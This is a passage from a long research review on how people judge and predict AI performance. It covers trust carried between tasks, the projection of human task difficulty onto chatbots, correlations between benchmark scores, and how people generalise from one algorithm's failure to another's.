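| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was clearly the best of the eight models at 50%, and still the best at 90%. At 99% it was the worst, and the best was Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model.

The researchers attribute this to false confidence created by large models. A strong model usually gets the first question right, which makes people more confident about its other answers, including the wrong ones. In one example, Llama-2 (70B) worked out where a soccer player ended up after several players swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that the model would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

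But the evidence for the reversal is weak. At 99%, the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only 0.013. The beliefs also came from BERT, because no one was asked about GPT-4 or Alpaca by name. With a second scoring method, GPT-4 again scored worst at 99% but was still the best of the eight models at 95%.

More importantly, the score ignores how many mistakes a model makes. When α is 99, it measures almost only how much people doubt wrong answers. People's estimated average confidence in the wrong answers was a little over 60% for both models, and slightly higher for GPT-4. If a strong model gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong and a weak one gets 60 wrong, and people accept 63% of the strong model's mistakes and 61% of the weak one's, they would accept about 13 mistakes from the strong model and 37 from the weak one. The survey suggests that people are no better at spotting where a larger model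 will fail, but it does not show that they would be safer with a smaller one.

### How far the results apply

The respondents were paid $2.50 and typically finished in 12 minutes, or 48 seconds per pair, which isn't long to read two exam questions and make two estimates. They first had to pass two comprehension checks. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) shows why such checks matter. In a pilot of a related study with six Prolific users, the researchers trusted the answers of only two. Carelessness could explain some of the unchanged estimates in the larger survey, but it is unlikely to explain the predictable changes, since it wouldn't depend on what the questions were about.

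Outside a survey, people usually know which product they are using and have heard something about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models after reading a description that matched, exaggerated or understated its abilities. Before using the model, people who had read an exaggerated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present. Since the survey by Vafa and colleagues left out names and descriptions, it measures how people generalize from an answer when they know almost nothing else about the model.

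It also showed people only one answer at a time, always to a question with a single correct answer. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested a longer sequence and a more open task. They had 577 US adults watch an AI tool make ten attempts at drawing a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid less when they had seen more failures, but not by much. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, its value to them would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. They may have had good reasons to bid differently from those values, since they had to write their own instructions for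 the tool.

The models tested are also old. Today's models get most MMLU questions right, so someone who sees one correct exam answer and expects another will usually be right. Expecting one success to follow another could still mislead people about longer and less familiar tasks, which the survey didn't cover. The way people make these predictions may have changed too. Rambachan told MIT that people might get better at predicting language models by using them more.

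The data that Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed give some support for this. Over a task, the average gap between people's ratings of the AI and its real accuracy shrank from 0.305 to 0.211 among those who changed their rating at least once, but stayed at 0.295 among those who never did. However, these people learned after every round whether the AI had been right, feedback that chatbot users often don't get. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also found that people carried their expectations over into the next task.

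No one appears to have repeated the original survey with newer models. The closest extension studies AI's choices rather than its knowledge. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid people to predict the choices an AI would make for a user in problems involving risk, patience, sharing and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to people's own choices than to the AI's. Predictions also varied from person to person in the same direction as their own choices.

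Stringham and colleagues tested whether people get better at predicting GPT-3.5's failures after being taught where it tends to fail. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the model for each of 20 exam questions, then gave them the lesson and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen improved, but there was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. Participants' accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied what they had learned to questions it didn't fit.

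## Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI

Human projection is the assumption that whatever predicts how well a person will do at a task, such as how hard people find it, also predicts how well an AI will do. We think less of a person who can't add two small numbers than of one who can't do calculus, and we may judge a chatbot the same way. Vafa and colleagues found that people share some rule for generalizing from one answer to another, and Dreyfuss and Raux propose that human projection is a large part of that rule.

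### How much one answer reveals about a person

Dreyfuss and Raux start from what they call the ability model, which resembles methods for scoring standardized tests. It assigns each person a single level of ability and each task a level of difficulty. More able people do at least as well on every task, and everyone does at least as well on easier tasks as on harder ones. The model also assumes that success is better evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is better evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

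Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be able or weak. An able person succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak person succeeds at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. By Bayes' rule, because the odds start out even, the probability that the stranger is able after one result is the chance that an able person would get that result, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance for a weak person. An able person fails an easy task 5% of the time and a weak person 40% of the time, so the probability that the stranger is able after failing an easy task is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%.

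| Result | Chance if able | Chance if weak | Belief that the person is able | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing seen yet | – | – | 50% | 35% |
| Easy failure | 5% | 40% | 11% | 16% |
| Hard failure | 40% | 90% | 31% | 25% |
| Easy success | 95% | 60% | 61% | 41% |
| Hard success | 60% | 10% | 86% | 53% |

When someone fails an easy task, we think much less of their ability, because able people hardly ever fail easy tasks. Success at a hard task impresses us because less able people hardly ever manage it. Passing an easy task or failing a hard one changes our opinion less, because both are common among able and less able people.

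### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Now suppose that an AI gets 80% of questions right, however hard people find them. Someone asks it ten easy questions, and it gets eight right. If she applies the same rule, she concludes there is only a 38% chance that the AI is able, because able people rarely get two out of ten easy questions wrong. She then expects it to get 29% of hard questions right.

Her colleague tries the AI on ten hard questions and also sees eight right answers. He is almost certain that it is capable, so he expects it to get 95% of easy questions right. Both saw the AI do equally well, but she underestimates its success rate on hard questions by about 50 percentage points, and he overestimates its success rate on easy ones by 15. If they had ignored difficulty, both would have expected about 80%.

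People may project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI as

expected difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

where λ, the degree of projection, runs from 0 to 1. In their derivation, people start from how hard a task is for humans and adjust this using whatever they know about AI. The less reliable their knowledge of AI, the closer λ is to 1. For this reason they decline to call projection a bias. Someone who knows almost nothing about a chatbot may have no better guide than human difficulty, and learning about each kind of task separately would take much longer.

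### Guesses about school mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed to know how hard each task was for people, so they had adults recruited online solve 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools. The adults got about 95% of answers right on the easiest tenth of the problems and about 21% on the hardest tenth. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems and failed roughly a fifth at every level of difficulty.

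In the first experiment, 911 people each solved ten of these problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate estimates. The instructions never mentioned difficulty, and neither group knew about the other.

People estimated ChatGPT's accuracy at around 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated it on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones. Estimates for a random person fell much further, from about 85% to 30%. This may mean that people project human difficulty onto AI only about half as strongly as they apply it to other people. Or they may simply think that computers are good at mathematics. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates for a random person fell almost as little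 as estimates for ChatGPT did, which supports the second explanation.

Participants then estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, saw a result on a different problem, and revised their estimate. In the regressions, a success by ChatGPT on one of the hardest problems raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on one of the easiest problems lowered estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest. For human test-takers, the gaps were about 16 points for successes and 11 for failures.

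Failures may have had a weaker effect partly because participants were always predicting a hard problem. Failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, but the easy problem is less similar to the one being predicted, so these two differences have opposite effects on predictions. The failure groups were also a more selected sample, because the researchers replaced participants who got a comprehension question wrong, and more people in those groups did.

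The experiment shows fairly clearly that people use human difficulty to predict AI performance. Whether this misleads them depends on the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the problems to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Its success rate fell by roughly 0.3 percentage points for each point of human difficulty, close to the 0.32-point fall in participants' estimates for ChatGPT. Those estimates would have matched the effect of difficulty on Bard quite well, but they would have been too optimistic overall because Bard solved only about two-thirds of the problems.

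GPT-4 solved about 95% of the problems and did only slightly worse on the harder ones. People who gave it a 90% chance on the easiest problems and a 65% chance on the hardest would have been nearly right about the easiest but far too pessimistic about the hardest. When a model can solve almost everything in a subject, human projection can still make people underestimate it, but can hardly make them overestimate it.

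### Why projection leads to all or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux show why people who fully project human difficulty onto an AI may not find out what it is good at, even after using it for a long time. Suppose a manager can give easy and hard tasks to her staff or to an AI. Her staff succeed at 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI succeeds at 66% of both. She should give the hard tasks to the AI and the easy ones to her staff.

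A manager who thinks of ability as a single scale tries an AI on the hard tasks and sees it beat her staff easily. She concludes that it must be better at the easy tasks too, and hands those over as well. When it does worse than her staff on them, she looks for the one level of ability that best explains all the results, rather than concluding that the AI is good at one kind of task and bad at the other. If that level is above her staff's, she keeps using the AI for everything, and if it is below, she stops using it altogether.

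Once the manager stops using the AI, she sees no more results that could correct her low opinion of it, so she may never start again, however good it is. If she fully projects human difficulty onto the AI, she also can't settle on using it for only one kind of task, even when that would be best. The proof uses Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which a person believes the best explanation of the results among those she can consider, which for the manager don't include the right one, and makes the best choice given that belief.

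The same assumption can lead managers to overestimate or underestimate AI. Those who use it for everything overestimate it on easy tasks, and those who avoid it underestimate it on hard ones. In a version of the model where AI improves over time, the assumption makes people adopt AI too late and then use it for too many tasks.

### Morgan and the black box

The second experiment used mathematics problems with the manager's success rates. Participants made 60 decisions, 30 about easy problems and 30 about hard ones. Each time, they gave the problem to a person or an AI, saw whether their choice had solved it, and earned 3 cents if it had. At the end, they chose either people or the AI for ten more problems of each kind.

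About half of the 117 participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a humanlike logo whose example answers appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. The others worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without mentioning humans. In the final choice, 34% of the Morgan group (about 20 people) gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group (about nine). The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, and 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group chose it.

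These results fit the prediction that a more humanlike AI encourages projection, but they also show that full projection is an extreme case. More than half of the Morgan group settled on a division of labor that, according to the theory, people who project fully would never choose. Giving all 20 problems to the AI would also be only a small mistake, yielding about 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for giving them all to people.

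Dreyfuss and Raux had run the experiment before with 309 people. Fewer people in the black-box group gave everything to the AI that time as well, but the group wasn't more likely to make the best choice. Many participants seemed to have misjudged which problems people found harder, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second run. The black-box group made better decisions only in that second run, which had fewer people.

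The humanlike presentation also raised expectations. Before the 60 decisions began, people expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and 79% of the hard ones, but expected the black box, which was the same AI, to solve 75% and 63%. This higher opinion of Morgan could explain why more people gave it every problem, even if they weren't projecting. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers controlled for these expectations, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

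Comparing participants in the earlier, larger sample gives better evidence of projection. At the start, participants who rated Morgan 10 points higher than others on easy problems tended to rate it 4.5 points higher on hard ones, compared with 1.5 points higher for the black box. By the end, these differences had fallen to 2.6 points for Morgan and 0.7 for the black box, and the latter is too small to distinguish from zero. People were quicker to treat the two kinds of problem as separate when the AI didn't seem human.

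But the Morgan group learned as well. Its final estimates of Morgan's success rate averaged 71% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones, so on average people had noticed that difficulty made little difference. They put human success on easy problems at 72%, when it was actually 78%. Some participants may have given Morgan the easy problems simply because they thought it was about as good as people at them.

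We also can't tell from the experiment which part of the presentation mattered. It could have been the name, the logo or the typing, or the words "black box" may have put people off. A company that gave its chatbot a human name but changed nothing else might see a much smaller effect.

### Strange mistakes and reasonable ones

People can also project onto AI their sense of which questions are alike. Dewey, the parenting chatbot in the third experiment, finds the closest match to each question in a prepared collection and shows the answer to that match, which a person has checked in advance. When Dewey goes wrong, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

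For example, a parent might ask which brand of car seat to buy. Answers about where in the car to install the seat and about the best brand of baby food are both useless. A person who wasn't listening carefully might give the first answer, but it would be very odd for them to give the second.

Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real exchanges like this. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but had said that a reasonable person would be much less likely to give one, the strange answer, than the other, the reasonable one. Each participant saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Strange answers lowered people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and lowered their trust by 75% more. Fewer of the people who saw strange answers later chose a link to the chatbot.

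Both groups judged the same chatbot, so their opinions can't have differed because of its quality. But people may not always be wrong to hold strange mistakes against a chatbot. If a parent were comparing several chatbots, the one that confused car seats with baby food might be the worst at understanding questions. Dreyfuss and Raux show that most of Dewey's answers were useful despite its odd mistakes, but they didn't compare it with other chatbots.

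Strange mistakes also have the advantage that people notice them. A parent who asks a chatbot about car seats and gets advice about baby food won't use it to choose a seat, but could easily act on a plausible answer that is slightly wrong. In MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers may not want simply to maximize the quality of a chatbot's answers, and could also consider how people will interpret its mistakes, since some damage trust more than others. But if developers removed only the strange mistakes, people would trust the chatbot more, and the remaining mistakes would be the ones they are least likely to catch.

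### When easy mistakes made little difference

In a diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people bid for a chance to win 50 cents with an AI tool. The tool failed on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The researchers expected mistakes on easy diagrams to do more damage than mistakes on hard ones.

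Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones. The estimated difference, which rounds to 1 cent, was no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also predicted that the gap would grow when people saw more failures, but it didn't.

This result conflicts with the mathematics experiment less than it seems to. In that experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered people's estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. A 5-point drop in the chance of winning 50 cents is worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and their results are compatible with anything from no effect to one of around 3 cents. Their results rule out a large penalty for easy mistakes, but not one as small as Dreyfuss and Raux found.

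The researchers' explanation is that people care about whether an AI's pattern of failures matches what they expected and whether they can see that pattern clearly. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. In the diagram experiment, the tasks appeared in order of difficulty and the failures were grouped at one end, so both patterns were easy to spot. In the mathematics experiment, people saw a single result and had to guess the rest, which gave them more reason to judge difficulty by what is hard for people. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing this explanation by making the failures depend on something people are unlikely to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

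If participants did spot the pattern, their average bid may still not have changed. Someone who has seen the tool fail at simple diagrams and succeed at complex ones should bid less to use it on a simple diagram and more on a complex one. Participants bid on two easy tasks, four of medium difficulty and two hard ones, so these changes could cancel out. Analysing the bids for easy and hard tasks separately would show whether this happened.

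Alternatively, mistakes on easy tasks may affect what people think of AI but not what they will pay for it. Before and after the experiment, participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Mistakes on easy tasks lowered these ratings by 0.09 points more than mistakes on hard tasks did. Because the statements are about AI in general, this would mean people generalized from one tool to the whole technology. But the evidence is weak, because the p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.07 in the more usual two-sided test.

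Anthis and colleagues did find a clear difference among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. In this group, those who saw five easy failures bid much less than those who saw five hard ones. They also bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely and had seen the same five easy failures. This fits the idea that people who know little about AI rely most on human difficulty to judge what it can do.

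The finding is exploratory, though. It appeared only among people who saw five failures, and it was one of dozens of comparisons, although the researchers corrected for that. Its standard errors of 1 or 2 cents are surprisingly small for part of the sample, since comparisons across the whole sample had standard errors of about a cent. Each person made eight bids, and an analysis that treated those bids as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Confirming the finding would take a new experiment with many more people who don't follow AI.

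### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

People also use human behavior to predict what an AI will choose when there is no right answer, as He and colleagues found. In January 2025, before predicting what the AI would choose for a user, their 300 American participants made nine decisions of their own involving money. The AI was GPT-4o, though participants weren't told this. These are the average results for four of the decisions:

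| Decision | People's own choice | Prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. People expected the AI to cooperate about as often as they did, but it rarely cooperated. In the first bet, they expected it to take slightly more risk than people, but it took much less.

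Participants also expected the AI to share their tastes. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than another participant predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Participants may have been partly repeating their own earlier answers, but generous people also predicted more generosity from the AI in a tenth problem that they hadn't answered.

People also show this second habit when predicting other people. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 other people to predict the choices of human participants. These predictors projected their own tastes about as strongly as those predicting AI had, but their average predictions were much more accurate and close to the participants' actual choices. In the school mathematics experiment, too, people predicted other people much better than they predicted ChatGPT.

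Experience with AI did not seem to help people predict what GPT-4o would do. Those who used AI at least two days a week or paid for a subscription did no better than others. This seems to conflict with the diagram experiment, where people who followed AI seemed less troubled when it failed at easy tasks. But most people use chatbots to look things up, so they learn little about how a chatbot would bet or share money.

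The size of the mismatch depends on the model and how it is used. GPT-4o had to answer immediately, without working through the problem, and had no information about the user's tastes. Some predictions were closer to the choices of smaller models, and a current assistant that remembers its user might choose more as the user would. He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own tastes onto AI despite these changes, since people with different tastes can't all be right about the same AI choice.

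People who overestimate how similar an AI's choices are to their own can delegate too much. In the theoretical model of He and colleagues, an improvement in the AI can leave such a user worse off. Suppose that a user loses 1 point if she makes a decision without looking into it, and more than 1 point if she looks into it first. If she delegates, she loses the square of the distance between the AI's choice and the one she would want, but she believes this distance is half its true size. When the distance is 3, she expects to lose 2.25 points by delegating, so she decides for herself and loses 1. If the AI improves and the distance falls to 1.5, she expects to lose only about 0.56 points, so she delegates and loses 2.25.

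If the distance is 2.1, she believes it is 1.05 and expects to lose 1.10 points by delegating, so she decides for herself and loses 1 point. If a better AI reduces the distance to 1.9, she believes it is 0.95 and delegates because she expects to lose 0.90 points, but she actually loses 3.61. The participants in the experiment only made predictions, so the results can't show how often people make this mistake when they delegate real decisions to an AI.

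## Carrying trust in an assistant from one task to the next

Someone who has used a chatbot to correct a letter may then ask it to plan a weekend away or identify a plant in a photo. She has to decide whether to rely on it, often knowing only how well it did a different task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured how much of people's belief in an AI assistant carries over to a new task and whether people act on that belief.

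### One assistant, three levels of accuracy

The study had 240 participants, whose ratings of the AI the same researchers reanalyzed in *The Belief Update Gate*. The assistant was a simulation with prepared answers, so the researchers could set its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about images. Each person completed ten rounds of each task, for a total of 7,200 rounds, and in each round either answered themselves or let the AI answer. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the six possible task orders, so each task came first, second and third equally often. Participants received a £2.25 fee and could earn up to £3 more for good performance.

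The assistant's accuracy was fixed for each task, so nobody saw it do well at grammar. This makes it hard to separate the effect of watching it fail from the effect of having just done ten grammar questions. An accuracy of 30% is also oddly low for the grammar task, because people only had to say whether a sentence was correct, and random guessing would get about half of the answers right.

### Updating at half speed

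To work out how far people should have changed their minds, the researchers treated each starting belief as if it came from answers the person had already seen. Suppose someone believes an assistant has a 70% chance of being right, as firmly as if she had seen it get 7 out of 10 answers right. It then gets 4 of the next 10 right. By Bayes' rule, she should combine the two results into 11 out of 20 and lower her estimate to 55%. If she updates half as much, she lowers it by 7.5 points instead of 15, to 62.5%.

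The researchers estimated how firmly people held their beliefs by asking what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one. The person in the example should say 8 out of 11 (73%) and 7 out of 11 (64%). Someone who held the belief less firmly would give estimates further apart.

On average, people's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 52% as far as Bayes' rule required. The figure was 47% to 49% when the researchers used less strict rules about which data to include. The 52% figure is based on only 3,430 changes in belief, less than half of the rounds, because the strict rules excluded people whose hypothetical answers failed basic checks. Careless answers that passed the checks would make people seem to update less than they did, since random errors in the predicted changes weaken the link between predicted and actual changes.

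The average includes the two-thirds of rounds in which people left their rating unchanged, so when they did change it, they must have moved it by more than half the ideal step on average. If the ideal step were the same size in every round, their changes would have been about one and a half times the ideal size. The real figure is probably lower, because people were more likely to change their rating after a surprising result, when the ideal step is larger.

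### How much belief carried over

People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher than others started the next task about 3 to 4 points higher. But Biswas and colleagues also report other ways of measuring the carry-over, and these give quite different pictures:

| What differed by 10 points | Difference in the next starting belief |
|---|---|
| Belief after the previous task, comparing all participants | 4.3 points |
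| The same, partly allowing for each person's usual level | 3.0 points |
| The same, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4 points |
| The AI's real accuracy in the previous task | 0.9 points |

Some people think well of AI in general, so they rate it highly at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if they have learned nothing in between. In this experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. Comparing each person only with themselves removes these differences, and the remaining carry-over is too small to distinguish from zero. This estimate is probably too low, because each person changed task only twice, and the method tends to underestimate an effect when there are so few comparisons and earlier beliefs influence later ones.

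The best evidence that experience carries over is the effect of the AI's real accuracy on the previous task, because that task was assigned at random. People who had just seen the assistant get nine out of ten right started the next task about 5 points higher than people who had seen it get three out of ten right. If the belief in the earlier example was typical, someone updating at half speed would have ended those two tasks 15 points apart, so a third of the gap would have carried over. This fraction roughly agrees with the 3-to-4-point estimate, but it depends on how firmly people held their beliefs.

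*Mind the Gap!* (2025), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, found carry-over with a writing tool that used a real language model. People wrote advertisements in English and Spanish, and those who used the tool in Spanish first relied on it less when they wrote in English. Starting in English had either no effect on later use or a moderately positive one.

### What made people delegate

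People were more likely to let the AI answer if they thought it would be right, and less likely if they were confident in their own ability. For someone with a 50% chance of letting the AI answer, being 10 points more confident in the AI went with a 55% chance, and being 10 points more confident in themselves went with a 46% chance. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI mattered more than self-confidence, but the difference isn't large. The researchers also didn't assign beliefs or confidence at random, so something else could explain part of both relationships.

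The kind of task mattered more than either. Someone with a 50% chance of delegating a grammar question would have had about a 76% chance of delegating an image question, given the same belief in the AI. Belief would have to differ by 65 points to have the same effect. Perhaps people felt able to judge a sentence but not to answer a factual question about a photo.

The carry-over could have done only limited harm. Seeing the assistant do very well rather than very badly raised people's starting belief on the next task by about 5 points, which would raise the chance of delegating from 50% to between 52% and 53%.

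In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using one AI agent, trust also depended on the task. The students trusted the agent least with drafting emails, which was also the task where they most wanted to approve its work first. They may have been thinking about how hard it is to take back an email, rather than how well the agent writes.

### Should a rational user start afresh?

Users often don't know how good the model behind an app is, so any task they try gives them some evidence of how it will do at others. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as a mistake, arguing that "rational users would reset their beliefs" when they start a new task. That would be right if an assistant's success at one task were no evidence of how it would do at another.

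Suppose an app is equally likely to run on a strong model or a weak one. The strong model answers 90% of image questions and 50% of grammar questions correctly, and the weak model answers 70% and 30%. Before trying the app, a user should expect it to get 40% of grammar questions right. She then asks ten image questions and gets nine right answers. This result is about three times as likely with the strong model, so the chance that she has the strong one rises to 76%, and she should now expect 45% on grammar. If she went back to 40%, she would be ignoring useful evidence.

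In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) built a model in which a rational person carries over more trust when tasks are more alike. They also showed 32 people a robot succeeding or failing at household tasks, such as picking up a cup or finding its way around a room, and ran a similar test with a simulated self-driving car. People's trust changed most for tasks of the kind they had watched, but it also changed for other kinds. With the household robot, people's trust in it to do the task they had watched differed from their trust in it to do a similar task by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.78 points for a different kind of task.

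### Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others

How far trust in an assistant should carry over from one task to another depends on how strongly models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the shared part the general factor. Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in AI in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Across 591 models and twelve tests, the average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

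Recent models that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 versions of leading models on twelve benchmarks (standard tests of AI), including some based on paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a typical correlation of 0.73 in its own data. Correlations were nearly as high between fields, such as math and coding, as within them.

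We can turn these correlations into a rough rule for users. If models vary equally in accuracy on two tasks, and the correlation between the tasks is 0.79, someone whose belief about one task rises by 10 points should raise her belief about the other by 7.9. If she has seen only ten answers, she doesn't need to reduce the 7.9 further, because she should already have allowed for the small sample when she updated her first belief. By this standard, people who raise the second belief by only 3 or 4 points adjust too little.

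But 0.79 is too high for many users, because part of it comes from comparing old models with new ones, which are better at almost everything. A user who already knows her chatbot is a recent model from a leading company learns less from its first few answers. According to Zhu, when Kearns removed the effect of model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. That would justify carrying over about 5 points in 10 from one task to the next.

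The figure could be lower still for tasks as different as grammar and images. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), models' scores on a visual reasoning test had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks, though the study tested at most ten models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller second pattern, in which some models, mostly versions of Claude, did better at carrying out computer tasks than their overall level would suggest, but worse at vision and advanced math.

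Epoch AI also asks why the general factor exists. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be training their models separately on each skill that customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But if developers improve each skill separately, good results on popular tasks are weak evidence of how well a model will do on an unusual task that nobody trained it for.

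The general factor may also be getting weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the factor explained 92% of the variation in four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on. But the later group had only four models, and Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still shows a strong general factor.

These studies suggest that people shouldn't be expected to reset their trust completely for each new task. Carrying over 3 or 4 points in 10 is about right or slightly too cautious for most pairs of tasks, and too much only if the tasks have very little in common. But the benchmarks compare models with one another, so they don't support carrying distrust from one company's product to another's, as people in other experiments have done.

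### A good model can still be bad at the next task

A model can do much worse at one task than at another even when performance on the two is highly correlated. In the app example, the model that is better at images is always better at grammar too, so the correlation is perfect. Yet both models score 40 points lower on grammar than on images. Nine right answers out of ten on images should make the user slightly more hopeful about grammar, but she would be badly wrong to expect nine out of ten on grammar too.

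Benchmark studies usually remove differences in difficulty between tests by measuring each model against the average score on each test. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) kept these differences when they analyzed the scores of more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. The choice of benchmark accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, compared with 9% for who submitted the model and 4% for its basic design, though they separately linked about 40% to model size. How hard a test is for AI in general therefore matters at least as much as which model is tested.

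Participants in the assistant experiment seem to have missed this kind of difference. Among people with the same belief after the previous task, average starting beliefs for grammar, travel planning and images were within 3 points of each other, while the assistant's actual accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. The experiment exaggerates the mistake, because participants could hardly have guessed that an AI would do worse than a coin flip at grammar. But someone who assumes that an assistant is about equally good at everything will make larger errors than someone who carries over a few points too much trust from one task to the next.

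### Why single answers rarely show the effect

Vafa and colleagues found that seeing one answer from a model usually didn't change how well people expected it to do on another, randomly chosen question. Trust could still carry over between tasks if each answer has only a small effect. Seeing nine right answers rather than three raised people's starting belief on the next task by about 5 points, or less than 1 point per answer. Few people would bother to revise an estimate by so little after a single question.

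The two studies also asked about different things. A person may think a correct answer about chemistry is weak evidence of how well the assistant will answer a particular legal question, but still treat ten good answers as some evidence about the assistant as a whole. Lasting differences between people also account for part of the 3-to-4-point estimate, and that part could arise without anyone changing their mind.

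## Generalizing from one AI system's failure to other systems

People carry trust in an assistant from one task to the next, and they also judge AI systems they have never used by what a different system did. For example, someone who reads that an algorithm wrongly cut a disabled woman's care in Arkansas may distrust an algorithm in Kentucky that another contractor built.

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested whether people generalize from one failure more about algorithms than about people. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants and registered their plans before collecting data. Participants who read about an algorithm's failure were more likely to expect another algorithm to fail than those who read about a person's failure were to expect another person to fail. The researchers call this difference algorithmic transference. Earlier research had mostly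 examined how people judge an algorithm after its own mistakes, as Anthis and colleagues later did with easy and hard diagrams.

### From Arkansas to Kentucky

One of the experiments used a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy. Arkansas had given her 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 the state recalculated her hours with an algorithm, which cut them to 32 without explanation. The 205 participants, recruited on a website for small paid tasks, read either this story or the same story with "a person" in place of "an algorithm".

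They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap of 0.48 points is about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). If we picked one participant from each group at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

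The gap was almost the same (4.81 to 4.30) in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans, even though they read about a failure in Britain's benefit system and then answered a question about Social Security in Arkansas. It was also almost the same (5.30 to 4.78) among 202 people with training or jobs in computing and other high-tech fields.

All of these groups read about a failure before rating the other state's system, so part of the gap may come from an existing belief that algorithms are worse than people at working out benefits. In some later experiments, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, so that both groups would start with the same expectations. But they didn't say whether people or algorithms had made those calculations, so participants could still have assumed that algorithms were worse.

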